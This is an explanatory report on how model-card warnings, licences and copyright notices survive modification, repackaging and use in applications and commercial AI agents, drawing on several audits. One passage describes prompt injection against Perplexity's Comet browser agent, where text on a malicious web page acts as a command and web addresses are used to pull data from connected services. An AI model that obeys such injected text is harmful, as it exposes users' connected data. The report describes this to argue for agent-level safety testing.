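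## What happens to a model card when the model is modified?

People who fine-tune or quantise a model publish the result on a new page with its own card, and they decide how much of the original card to repeat. The new model may have inherited faults that only the original card describes.

Laufer and colleagues made the broadest comparison of model cards before and after modification. They collected the metadata and card text of 1.86 million models and used the base-model field in the metadata to link each modified model to its parent. These links formed family trees, some nearly 40 generations deep. They compared the two cards in each parent-child pair.

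### Shorter and more standardised cards

Modification rarely leaves a model without a card. Only 67% of the models had one, but almost every model in a family tree did, even if it was just a few characters long. On average, the parent's card was roughly twice as long as the child's, a difference of about 5,000 characters. These figures imply that parents' cards averaged about 10,000 characters and children's about 5,000, so even the children's cards were long compared with the site's average of 3,576 and median of 2,073.

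These averages may not describe a typical pair. A base model counts once for every child it has, and a few have thousands. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *A First Look at Model Supply Chain* that by June 2025 developers had made 32,497 models directly from one small language model, Qwen1.5-0.5B. A few very long cards can also distort an average, and the longest in Laufer and colleagues' data had more than 18 million characters.

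About 30% of the derivatives had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues found these phrases only in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters, and suggest that they come from the software libraries people use to make such models. Training software can fill in the settings it used and the scores it measured, but the card's author still has to describe gaps in the training data, such as a lack of notes from children's wards. The unfilled templates in Rao and colleagues' data show that many authors don't.

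Laufer and colleagues also measured how much related models' documents resemble each other. They represented each text *i* as a list of numbers, v_i, with one number for each common word or two-word phrase. The number is high if the term is frequent in that text but rare in others. The similarity of two texts is then

similarity(i, j) = (v_i · v_j) / (‖v_i‖ × ‖v_j‖)

The main results concern metadata, but the text of the cards led to the same conclusion. Cosine similarity between two cards equals 1 if their lists of term weights are in the same proportions and 0 if they have none of the terms in common. Among fine-tuned models, the cards of two children of the same parent were more similar to each other than either was to the parent's card. This suggests that authors tend to replace the parent's text with something standard, such as a template. If they usually copied the parent's card and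 made a few changes, each child's card would be closest to the parent's. The comparison doesn't show what happened to any particular warning.

### What length cannot show

Some of the missing text is no longer needed. In 23% of parent-child pairs, the child had a different task from its parent, such as classifying text instead of generating it. Derivatives also listed fewer languages than their parents, with a strong drift towards English. The author of an English-only classifier has little reason to repeat the parent's translation scores.

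A short card that links to the parent model's card may also lose nothing that matters to a careful reader. Practice varies by author. The card for the converted copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 repeats a caveat about the training data, while the card for the BERT derivative only refers readers to BERT's possible biases.

No published study appears to have measured how often warnings carry over from a parent model's card to its child's. Researchers would have to take pairs in which the parent's card states a limitation and check whether the child's card states it too. Laufer and colleagues' public dataset, which includes the links between models, provides the material for such a study.

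The closest evidence comes from a study of popular models that counts original and modified models together. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) studied 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. They used a tool from the security organisation OWASP to convert each model's public documentation into an AIBOM, a machine-readable list of an AI system's components and their details. Only 16.74% of the lists included technical limitations, and 9.76% included a safety risk assessment.

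The true shares are probably higher, because the tool seems to miss a lot of text. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although such statements were common in the cards that Lang Oreamuno and colleagues read by hand. Comparisons between groups are more informative. Among models with neither a linked research paper nor a named dataset, 7.16% of the lists contained limitations, compared with 49.04% among models with both. Hobbyists' quantised copies are more likely to be in the first group, but so are obscure original models.

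However, the 269 models with the highest completeness score included many quantised or redistributed versions of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Some repackagers evidently provide about as much documentation as anyone on the site, perhaps by copying the original card. Even these models scored only 68.7 out of 100. The score measures whether fields have content, so a copied card would score as well as a newly written one.

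### Derivatives that do not name their parent

Some modified models don't link to their parent's card. Chen and colleagues sampled 378 text-generation models from the most-downloaded tenth of such models and checked their origins by hand, using developers' websites and code repositories. Of these models, 177 named a parent, 172 of them correctly. Another 79 named no parent but turned out to be derivatives. Counting both groups, 68.5% of the derivatives had a correct link, so for almost a third, readers had no direct route to the base model's warnings.

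Longer chains are more likely to have a missing link. In the clinic case, a developer can trace the warning about dosages only if the hobbyist names the university's model and the university names the base model. If authors omitted the field independently and at the rate Chen and colleagues found, both links would exist in 47% of such cases. This estimate could be too high, because the researchers sampled popular models, whose authors may be more careful than most.

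Large companies leave out the field too. Google's gemma-2b-it, a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, did not link to its base model. Hugging Face also has no tag for a model that someone has only converted to another file format, so one group that converted Qwen3-0.6B tagged the result as a fine-tune. A reader could conclude that the model's behaviour had changed and discount the original warnings.

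Laufer and colleagues' family trees include only declared relationships, which limits what their comparison can show. The missing derivatives might have worse cards than the rest, since their developers skipped a simple field. But gemma-2b-it would also be among them, and Google's cards contain more safety vocabulary than most.

Links can also stop working. During 17 weekly snapshots in 2025, Chen and colleagues found that owners deleted an average of 127 base models a week, which left 528 downstream models untraceable. Deleting a model's page also deletes its card, so a derivative whose author relied on a link to it loses the upstream warnings. Owners also made substantive updates to 145,445 models in the same period, but only 1,899 of these models used the metadata field that points to a newer version. A developer who follows a link may therefore find a card for different weights from those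 in the derivative.

More recent data is similar. In May 2026, Lu, Qian and Jin examined 191,375 Hugging Face repositories found by searching for compact and derived models, and 53.5% had a field naming an upstream model (*Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, 2026). This isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure of 68.5%, because some compact models are originals and have no upstream model to name.

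Research papers are often vague about which model a modified model came from. An expert on Lu and colleagues' team reviewed the evidence for 200 papers about such models. The evidence was good enough to assign the model to a broad family for 79% of the papers, but it clearly established one main upstream family for only 28%. Even a known family name is a poor guide to which warnings apply, because a name like "Llama" covers several generations of models with different documentation.

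Even a correct link to the base model doesn't show what the new author added. In Chen and colleagues' sample, a dataset was named for only 11 of the 41 fine-tunes. For the other 30, a developer could look up the base model's faults but not the faults in the data used to modify it.

### Quantised copies

Many people download a model from a page written by someone who only repackaged it. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025 and found that three organisations, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. All three mainly convert other developers' models into formats that are smaller or easier to run.

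Derived models have a smaller share in a broader count. Chen and colleagues attribute about 15% of all downloads to derived models and 82% to base models, with some overlap because a model can be both. The 22% figure, by contrast, covers only downloads of models less than a year old, which excludes a lot of automatic traffic to old base models. Chen and colleagues also relied on model creators' tags, so they would have missed any repackaged model that lacked one. Longpre and colleagues did not trust the tags and paid trained annotators to trace the origins of 2,875 of the most popular models.

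Documentation became scarcer over the same years. Models with disclosed and available training data made up 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 but 39.8% in 2025. Models without a documented licence rose from 17.3% to 31.2%. These figures include base models, so repackaging can't account for the whole decline in documentation, but the decline means that a repackager now often has less to pass on.

Wu and colleagues recommend that a quantised model's card name the base model and the quantisation method and explain the expected loss of quality. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a file format for running quantised models on ordinary computers. Only 19 cards stated which release of the quantisation software the author had used, and none recorded the computing environment. The same base model and nominal settings can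 produce different files in different environments, so an outsider cannot confirm from the card alone that a copy is faithful. Liu and Tsai did not look at warnings.

Quantisation can introduce faults. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. All the files were of models able to write code. Seven did not work. Six of these solved none of 164 programming tasks and the seventh solved six, although less compressed versions of the same models performed normally. The faulty files did not crash and produced text at the usual speed, so a user would have had to examine the answers to notice the problem.

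Patodiya then rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights and got exactly the same numbers. The quantisation recipe itself, rather than file corruption, had produced models that didn't work. For one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, adding a calibration step to the same recipe raised the score at three compression levels from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks.

The failures were rare and affected only heavily compressed versions of small models. But neither the library's pages nor the files' metadata recorded any test of whether the files worked. Copying the parent model's card in full would not have helped, because its author could not have known about a fault that someone else introduced later. The hobbyist in the clinic case would likewise have to test the quantised summariser for new faults and check whether the old warnings were still true.

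### Changes of licence

Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of parent and child models in 320,065 pairs and found that the licence had changed in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000.

To find the direction of change, the researchers counted the changes in both directions between each pair of the 20 most common licences. If 900 derivatives of Gemma models switched to the Apache licence and 100 went the other way, for example, the drift would run from Gemma to Apache. The researchers found 140 such drifts and searched for the single ordering of the 20 licences that agreed with as many of them as possible. The best ordering agreed with 132 of the 140, and 84.26% of the individual changes followed it. No ordering would fit nearly so well if licences changed at random.

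The first eight licences in the ordering, including those for Gemma and several generations of Llama, all had restrictions. Most of the last eight were permissive licences or "copyleft" ones, which allow any use but require people to share derivatives on the same terms. Laufer and colleagues conclude that licences usually loosen as people modify models.

However, the 84.26% figure is not the share of changes that loosened the terms, because the ordering does not always run from stricter to looser licences. For example, it places a non-commercial Creative Commons licence after Apache, so a change from Apache to that licence would follow the ordering while adding a restriction. The paper does not report how many changes removed a restriction.

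Some of these changes affect safety directly, because developers often put their rules on use in the licence. In Chae and colleagues' audit of 500 popular models, those with Llama or Gemma licences typically came with an acceptable use policy, while those with permissive licences typically did not. Gemma's terms include a duty to pass on the agreement and a ban on certain uses, such as sexually explicit chatbots. When derivatives of Gemma models changed licence, they most often switched to Apache or MIT, which contain neither provision.

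The original restrictions may remain even when the label changes. The author may have included the original agreement as a separate file, or may have meant the new label to cover only the new work. Some models are also subject to two sets of terms. According to Chae and colleagues, the models that DeepSeek made from other developers' models come under both the MIT licence and the original models' licences. A label of only "MIT" would omit the second set. An unchanged label, as in the other 85% of pairs, does not prove that the author passed on the text of the licence.

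Laufer and colleagues suggest that a preference for openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness could produce the same pattern, since a developer who never read the Gemma agreement might label a derivative as Apache because it is the most common licence on the site. A software firm that relied on that label would have no reason to look for Google's restrictions.

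## Do notices and use restrictions reach the applications that load a model?

In a typical Python program built on a downloadable model, the developer passes the model's name, such as "bert-base-uncased", to a standard loading function, which fetches the weights from Hugging Face when the program runs. The model card and licence stay on the model's page. Unless the developer copies something from that page into the application's files, other people will find only the model's name, and only if they read the code.

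*Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined how 401 open-source projects on GitHub identify the models they use. In 236 of them (58.9%), the model names appeared only in the source code. Another 85 (21.2%) named every model somewhere else, such as in a README or a configuration file. That share was 13.5% among projects with several models and 29.5% among projects with one. Only 47 projects (12%) specified a version for a model. Without a specified version, the program usually loads the one the owner published most recently, so a warning the developer read earlier may describe different weights.

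In 149 of the projects (37%), a user or developer could swap one model for another without changing the rest of the program. If the software firm in the clinic case sold an application like this, it would need a separate set of warnings for each model.

No published study appears to have counted how many applications repeat a model's safety warnings, so here too the evidence comes from copyright notices and licence terms.

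### From dataset to application

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, followed notices further along the chain than anyone else. They started with the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and proceeded as follows:

1. They kept the 148,729 models with at least one "like" and used the base-model field to add the models' ancestors, which made 152,246.
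2. They looked up the training datasets that owners had named. They could match 10,193 of 12,514 names to a dataset on the site, and these datasets led to 39,942 models.
3. They searched GitHub for the models' full names and found about 722,000 Python files in 194,674 projects.
4. A name in a file may only be part of a comment, so they converted each file into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the program, and checked it for 8,968 known ways of loading a model. This confirmed real use in 167,959 projects, of which 66,819 had at least one star, GitHub's equivalent of a like.
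5. They discarded everything that did not belong to a complete chain. This left 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications, which formed 124,278 chains.

There are so many chains because a popular model can appear in thousands of them. The chains include only about 0.3% of the models on the site. Owners had declared training data for 7.1% of all models and a base model for 29.6%, so most models could not have entered the study, however many applications used them. Owners who name their datasets may also be more careful about licences, but Jewitt and colleagues did not know whether this was true and declined to extrapolate their results to the rest of the site.

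The researchers next selected the 28,724 chains in which the dataset, the model and the application all had one of three permissive licences: MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD 3-Clause. These licences allow almost any use, but anyone who passes on a copy must include the licence text and keep the copyright notice. Courts have enforced such conditions. The paper cites the American case *Jacobsen v. Katzer* and a French appeal court's 2024 award of damages against the telecoms company Orange.

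The researchers looked for the texts by downloading files with names such as LICENSE, NOTICE, COPYRIGHT and README and running them through ScanCode, a tool that compares files with more than 32,000 licence texts and variants. They counted a licence as present if a file contained at least 90% of its text. They counted a copyright notice as present if ScanCode found a statement such as "Copyright 2024" followed by an organisation's name.

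| Permissively labelled | Number | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

The difference between models and applications probably comes from the design of the two sites. Developers on GitHub usually put the licence in its own file. On Hugging Face, an owner can enter "MIT" in the model card's metadata without adding the licence text, and the page still shows the label. Large organisations do this too. The researchers checked 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most-followed organisations, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, and only seven had both the licence text and a notice.

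The 74.2% for applications refers to the application's own licence, so it does not show how many applications include the terms of the model they load.

RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that almost 70% of about 2.9 million models scanned in May 2026 had no licence label. The permissively licensed models in the audit are therefore among the better documented.

### How many applications kept the notice

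Jewitt and colleagues traced notices only from datasets and models that had both the licence text and a copyright notice, because a developer can't keep a notice that doesn't exist. They stripped spaces and punctuation from each notice, converted it to lower case and searched for the resulting string in the files of the next model or application.

Models kept the dataset's notice in 16 of 58 dataset-to-model links (27.59%). Applications kept the model's notice in 121 of 2,104 model-to-application links (5.75%). Of the 2,227 applications that used at least one dataset or model with a complete notice, directly or through a chain, 142 (6.38%) kept at least one of the notices.

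The matching could undercount or overcount the notices that were kept. If a developer reworded a notice or put it in a file with an unusual name, the search would probably miss it. The researchers checked their choice of files against full scans of 1,089 repositories and found that it had picked up at least some of the licences in 93.6% of them. A company that publishes both a model and an application may put its standard copyright line in each, and the search would count that as a notice kept, although nobody had copied it from the model.

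A more serious problem is that many of these applications may not have needed the notice. The researchers identified applications by code that loads a model by name. Such code often downloads the model when someone runs it, so the application's developer publishes the code without distributing the weights. The Apache Software Foundation's guide for its own software projects, *Assembling LICENSE and NOTICE files*, says "Only bundled bits matter" and tells developers not to add notices for components that users download separately.

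That guide does not bind anyone else, but MIT and BSD licences also attach their conditions to copying or redistribution. Jewitt and colleagues treat the missing notices as a legal risk, but they did not separate applications that include a model's weights from those that fetch them, so some of the 1,983 links without a notice, perhaps most, may be lawful. Whether or not the omission is lawful, a person who receives the application does not get the notice.

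The researchers found 27 applications at the end of a chain in which both the dataset and the model had complete notices, and 12 of these (44.44%) kept both. They reasonably conclude that keeping both is feasible, but the rate can't be applied to other applications. Keeping two notices ought to be harder than keeping one, so a rate nearly eight times as high as 5.75% suggests that these 27 are unusual. Their developers may be exceptionally careful, or one organisation may have published the dataset, the model and the application, in which case a single copyright line could match both notices. Even if the 27 were a random sample, it is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 63%.

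### Ten thousand imagined links

The percentages for models and applications can be combined in a rough calculation. Imagine 10,000 links, each from a permissively labelled model to an application that loads it:

- links with a complete notice at the source: 10,000 × 3.2% = 320
- links where the application keeps it: 320 × 5.75% ≈ 18

About 9,982 applications would lack a complete notice from the model. In 9,680 of these cases (97%), the model's owner never supplied one, which is a failure to record under the five tests. The application's developer left the notice out in only about 302 cases.

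The calculation also shows that improving only the models' notices, or only how often applications keep them, would achieve little. If every application kept every complete notice, 320 would survive. If every model had a complete notice and applications kept them at the present rate, 575 would. More than nine in ten links would still fail in both cases.

These numbers depend on three assumptions. The first is that the share of links starting from a model with a complete notice equals the share of models that have one, 3.2%. This is doubtful, because popular models account for far more links than others. For example, 907 applications in the study use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model for comparing sentences, and the model's repository lacks the full licence text. The second is that the 5.75% would hold for other models, although the 2,104 links behind it come from a small number of models, and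 a few popular ones may dominate. The third is that every link can be traced, which is far from true of the site as a whole.

### Restrictions on use

Licences that restrict what people may do with a model matter more for safety than permissive licences, which have few conditions that could be lost. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) reports that use-restricting licences cover 12.1% of licensed models on Hugging Face, compared with 61.5% for open-source licences. But this minority of models includes the Llama and Gemma families, on which many applications depend.

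Such licences usually contain instructions for passing the restrictions on. The licence from CompVis (2022), the research group behind the original Stable Diffusion, requires anyone who distributes the model, or hosts it for remote use, to include the restrictions as an enforceable provision in their own legal agreements and to notify later users. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires a one-sentence copyright notice in a text file with every copy. The licence incorporates the acceptable use policy by linking to it, so a developer can keep the notice without including any of the restrictions in the same file.

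In an earlier audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, the same research group (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured whether applications adopted licences of this kind. They took 9,112 models with more than 20 likes and again parsed code to confirm their use, this time in 136,375 GitHub projects. They grouped licences into categories, such as permissive, non-commercial and machine-learning licences, the last of which often restrict use. They then wrote rules for which categories of application licence are compatible with each category of model licence.

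Of 362,424 links between models and applications where both licences were known, 128,568 (35.5%) broke licensing rules. The researchers say restrictive clauses disappeared in these cases when developers adopted permissive terms. In 84.9% of the conflicts, a permissively licensed application used a model with a machine-learning licence, and in another 7.0% it used a model with a non-commercial licence. Only 0.4% of links from models with machine-learning licences led to an application with a licence in the same category, compared with 25.3% for copyleft licences. Licences had already tended to loosen as people modified models, but they changed much more abruptly when models were built into applications.

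However, as with modified models, a new licence label does not prove that a restriction was lost. A developer can release their own code under the MIT licence and include the model's terms in a separate file. Jewitt and colleagues note that machine-learning licences commonly require this.

Few projects seem to have taken this route. The scan could find several licences in one project, but only 995 (0.2%) of the 513,561 licence entries in its results for applications are machine-learning licences. The number should be much higher if developers often kept a copy of the model's agreement among their licence files. However, a developer whose code only downloads the model may have had no duty to include the agreement. The person who runs that code gets the model from its own page, which still shows the original label. But that person may read the MIT licence in the application's files, assume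 that it covers everything and never visit the page.

The conflict rate also depends on the compatibility rules. Under the European Union's rules, 3.2% of the same type of link were in conflict, and under the rules from an earlier research project, 1.1% were. Jewitt and colleagues note that traditional rules were not designed for machine-learning licences and so do not cover their restrictions. This is a good reason to prefer the new rules, but it also means that the 35.5% depends largely on counting a machine-learning licence followed by a permissive one as a conflict.

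The figures are even higher when the rules for what counts as a conflict are broader. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, studied 12,180 GitHub projects and found a conflict in 52% of the chains that link an application to a model, or an application to a dataset through a model. Many of these conflicts don't involve restrictions on use. The most common conflict between an application and a model, at 23.5%, was an application with no licence that used a model under the Apache licence. Even combining the MIT and Apache licences counted as a conflict, because they differ on patents and attribution.

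Wang and colleagues were the only auditors to ask developers about the conflicts. They chose 60 to report, all in active, widely used projects where a change of licence could solve the problem. Developers confirmed 11, denied nine and had not answered the other 40. Six of the 11 confirmed cases involved AI licences that restrict use, and developers had fixed eight of the 11, so at least some of these restrictions had been left out by oversight.

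Even a restriction that reaches the application may have no effect. McDuff and colleagues call tools for tracking whether people obey licences with use restrictions "severely lacking". A scanner can detect that a program loads a restricted model, but usually not whether someone is using the program for a forbidden purpose.

### Are notices a fair proxy for warnings?

The argument for using notices as a proxy is that they should be the easiest text to preserve. A copyright notice is one fixed line that anyone can copy in seconds without knowing about machine learning, and licences make copying it a condition of passing on the work. A developer who passes on a hazard note has to understand it, judge whether it applies to the new product and often rewrite it for a different reader, usually without any legal duty to do so. If developers leave out copyright notices about 94% of the time, it seems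 optimistic to expect them to preserve hazard notes more often.

Some licences also tie the two together. ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigCode Open RAIL-M v1 License Agreement* is a copy of the licence that the research project BigCode wrote for its language models. It requires anyone who shares a model to "Retain all Explanatory Documentation", which it defines to include model cards. Anyone who shares a modified version must also add documentation of the same or better quality about their changes. Sharing includes offering the model as a web service. If the base model in the clinic case had this licence, the university, the hobbyist and the software firm would all have to retain the card with the sentence about dosages. The licence also prohibits using the model for medical advice that is meant to replace a professional's.

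Other licences include a duty to warn. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 requires developers to disclose to end users "any known dangers of your AI system", and the Llama 4 policy, reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, has the same clause. A developer who never sees the policy doesn't learn of this duty, so end users are less likely to be warned.

The main argument against the proxy is that developers have different reasons to care about copyright notices and safety warnings. An application works just as well without a copyright line. But a developer who reads that a model invents drug doses has a practical reason to act, because the product could fail and injure someone. They might remove the feature, add an automatic check or write a caution in their own words. All three would preserve the value of the warning, but a search for the original wording would miss them.

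Developers seem to give little thought to model licences. Wang and colleagues read 337 discussions about licences in GitHub projects, and only six (1.8%) concerned whether the project's licence was compatible with a model's. But indifference to licences is also common in ordinary software. *Open Source, Hidden Costs* (2025), a review of research on open-source licences, cites a survey in which almost half of developers admitted copying code from the programming forum Stack Overflow without attribution, and about two-thirds did not know the forum's licence. Developers who fail to credit copied code may still take a known hazard seriously.

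However, companies might pass on warnings less often than notices for commercial reasons. A copyright line on an "about" page costs a company nothing, but a prominent statement that its product has not been tested on dosages could lose it a sale.

The argument from ease is weak because it depends on the notices being compulsory, and they may not have been for applications that only download a model. The share of applications that carry a model's warnings could therefore be higher or lower than the 5.75%. That figure is better evidence about whether applications can be linked to their models, because a notice gives readers a clue to who made the model, and most applications in the audit did not provide even that. Yasmin and colleagues similarly found that most projects name their models only in the code.

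A licence can require a more visible link between an application and its model. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires companies that distribute the model to prominently display the words "Built with Llama". A doctor who saw them beside a patient summary would know which family of models to look up, though not which version. But the licence also allows the words to appear in a blog post or the product documentation, so a firm could comply without showing them to the doctor.

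## What do the end users of finished products get to see?

Most people who use a commercial AI product cannot search its code for the name of a model. They know only what the company shows on screen or publishes elsewhere and what other people find out, so audits of open-source projects reveal little about what these users can learn. The broadest evidence on commercial products covers AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or updating customer records, with little supervision.

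### Thirty AI agents

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. From 95 candidates, they kept general-purpose products that people could use without programming and that were either popular or from a major developer. Twelve are chat products, such as ChatGPT and Claude Code. Five mainly operate a web browser, computer or phone, and 13 are enterprise platforms on which businesses set up their own agents.

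Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, on subjects from its price to its memory. They relied on public documents, websites and demonstrations and did not test the agents' behaviour. A second researcher reviewed every entry. The team gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. About 23% responded, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. They cover guardrails, sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment), risk evaluation, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, rewards for reporting security flaws, and known incidents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%). Among the other 1,110 entries, 92 (8%) were empty.

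The paper has two versions, which give different totals for all empty fields. The first, from February 2026, gives 198, as does the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. The version for a June conference and the project's website both give 227. The shares of empty safety fields also changed slightly.

| Type of agent | Agents | Empty safety fields (June) | Share (June) | Share (February) |
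|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 | 44% | 43% |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 | 60% | 64% |
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 | 66% | 63% |

Browser agents had the worst documentation in February, and enterprise platforms had the worst in June. Because there are so few browser agents, one or two fields account for the whole change in their share, and the ranking of these two groups means little. The gap between these groups and the chat products is much larger.

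The companies disclosed no results of internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and the researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (The number is given as two in one passage of the paper, but as four in the main findings and on the website.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published these cards, and they also make the models inside the products. No company in the Index published a system card for an agent it had built on another company's model.

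Companies are not at fault for every empty field. Only eight agents had known security incidents or reported concerns, and the field for these would apparently be empty for the rest. Claude Code, the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, is one of those eight agents. Companies may also have tested their products privately or given the results to business customers under contract.

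The sample is also biased in the other direction, because it consists mostly of products from large or well-known companies, which have more staff to write documentation and more journalists watching them. It leaves out specialised products, so the patient-record summariser in the clinic case would not have qualified. Small firms that sell such products might publish less than the companies in the Index, though a firm selling to hospitals might have to publish more. The AI Agent Index website still lists the 2025 edition as current, so there are no newer figures for comparison.

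### Safety documents for the wrong system

Outside China, almost all the agents depend on OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. A company that builds on one of these can refer customers to the long, detailed system card that the model's maker wrote. Leon Staufer told the University of Cambridge that agent developers often "tick the AI safety box" by pointing to the underlying language model, and disclose little or nothing about the safety of the agent itself.

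He objects that an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory, planning and rules, which the model's developer may never have seen. In 2025, for example, security researchers found that Perplexity's browser agent Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text on a malicious web page acts as a command to the agent. Other attacks used web addresses to extract data from services the user had connected. The severity of such a flaw depends on what the company lets the agent open and do, which a test of the model in an ordinary conversation would not cover.

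Perplexity has published research on reducing prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or third-party test of Comet itself. They rated Comet among the most autonomous agents in the AI Agent Index. According to the Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the agents operate at "frontier levels" of autonomy, and safety evaluations of the agent itself have been published for only four of them.

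Companies that build products on a model have a reasonable case for relying partly on the model's documents. It would be wasteful for dozens of them to repeat the developer's tests of, say, the model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that dependence on a few models could make evaluation simpler, because evaluators can concentrate on those. But referring to the model's system card helps only with faults that the product shares with the model, so each company would still need to test whatever it added.

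The Index's 56% measures how little companies publish about the safety of their own additions, not how often they omit a model developer's warnings. The researchers recorded only features of the agents and deliberately left out those of the underlying models, so a company that copied every relevant caveat from Claude's system card into its help pages would have received no credit.

Many of the companies publish material labelled as safety or trust. For half of the agents, they refer to a general AI safety framework, and all but five agents have documented security or compliance standards, such as SOC 2, which covers a company's controls over customer data. Buyers have good reasons to want these, but they concern the company's procedures, and a doctor could not learn from them whether a summariser makes mistakes with doses. Companies had published ability benchmark scores for nine agents,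 often without matching safety results.

### The paid route, from system card to customer

The Foundation Model Transparency Index showed that product makers who pay for access to a closed model can usually find its developer's advice on using it safely, but much less information about its risks. Product makers vary widely in what they tell their own customers, even when they use models from the same developer.

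ChatGPT Agent and HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building agents that work with customer records, both run on OpenAI models. OpenAI published a system card specifically for ChatGPT Agent, with evaluations covering risks including hallucinations, unfairness, attempts to bypass the safeguards, cyber capabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Staufer and colleagues found that HubSpot's documents on Breeze focus on compliance. HubSpot mentions a protective layer around the model and a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, but doesn't give the method or results.

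HubSpot's software also chooses automatically among OpenAI's models, so a customer might not know which system card applies to a particular answer. Nine of the agents in the Index let customers switch between models from several providers. If a business switches providers, its staff may see the same screen as before even though a different provider's warnings now apply.

Some of these differences are understandable, because OpenAI controls both the model and the agent and can test them together. HubSpot cannot anticipate every way its customers will set up an agent, and the customers cannot inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as a joint product that neither party fully controls. HubSpot requires approval of an agent's actions by default, but customers can set up agents that start automatically and act in the background without approval. The customer might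 therefore have to provide the most relevant warning, despite probably knowing the least about the model.

On enterprise platforms, a shop's employee who sets up an agent can read the platform's documentation, but the shop's customers see only a chat window or an email. The platforms generally leave it to the business to tell customers that they are dealing with AI. Of all 30 agents in the Index, 21 have no documented practice of disclosing this by default to users or third parties. People who don't know that a reply came from a model have no reason to look for the model's limitations.

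Companies that host models add another page of documentation between the developer and the product. NVIDIA's online catalogue, for example, includes RakutenAI-7B, an older Japanese language model from the technology company Rakuten. The catalogue's model card identifies the base model as Mistral-7B-v0.1, so a customer can look up the original documentation. The card also says "This model is ready for commercial use", followed by the developer's name and the licence. This may only mean that the licence allows commercial use, but a hurried buyer could easily take it as an assurance that somebody had checked the model's safety for products. The example shows that a host may add its own reassurance, though one page isn't enough to show how catalogues in general treat warnings.

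### Base models that came to light after release

Users can't look up a base model's warnings if the company selling the product doesn't tell them which model it used. In March 2026, the company behind the code editor Cursor released Composer 2, a model that writes and edits software. Its announcement described the model as "frontier-level coding intelligence" but did not mention that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*.

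VentureBeat credits the discovery to a developer known as Fynn, who routed Cursor's network traffic through a debugging tool and found the model's identifier within hours of the launch. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese* (2026) instead credits employees of Kimi's developer. In both accounts, Cursor acknowledged the base model only after others had found it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes Cursor's Lee Robinson as saying that only about a quarter of the computing power used to build the final model went into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training.

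Users cannot tell from that proportion how many of Kimi's faults remained. Finding out would require tests of both models. Later in March, Cursor's research team published the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which identifies Kimi K2.5 as the base and states that the team chose it after internal tests of coding knowledge and other abilities. On Cursor's own benchmark, which uses tasks from its engineers' work, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3.

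The main text has no comparable safety results for the two models, but it describes tests of how Composer 2 handles ambiguous requests and interruptions, and whether it leaves code alone when a user has only asked a question. The team also noticed new faults during training. For example, the model began to leave long passages of its reasoning in code comments. The team sometimes adjusted the training rewards to correct such faults. Kimi's documentation could not have contained warnings about faults that only appeared during Cursor's training.

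A programmer who adopted Composer 2 on launch day could have discovered its base model only by inspecting the network traffic, but by the end of the month its users could trace it to Kimi and look up Moonshot's documents. Information about the next version spread faster. On the day Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May, *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reported that it used the same Kimi checkpoint. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company is also training new models from scratch, and these would have no outside base model to disclose.

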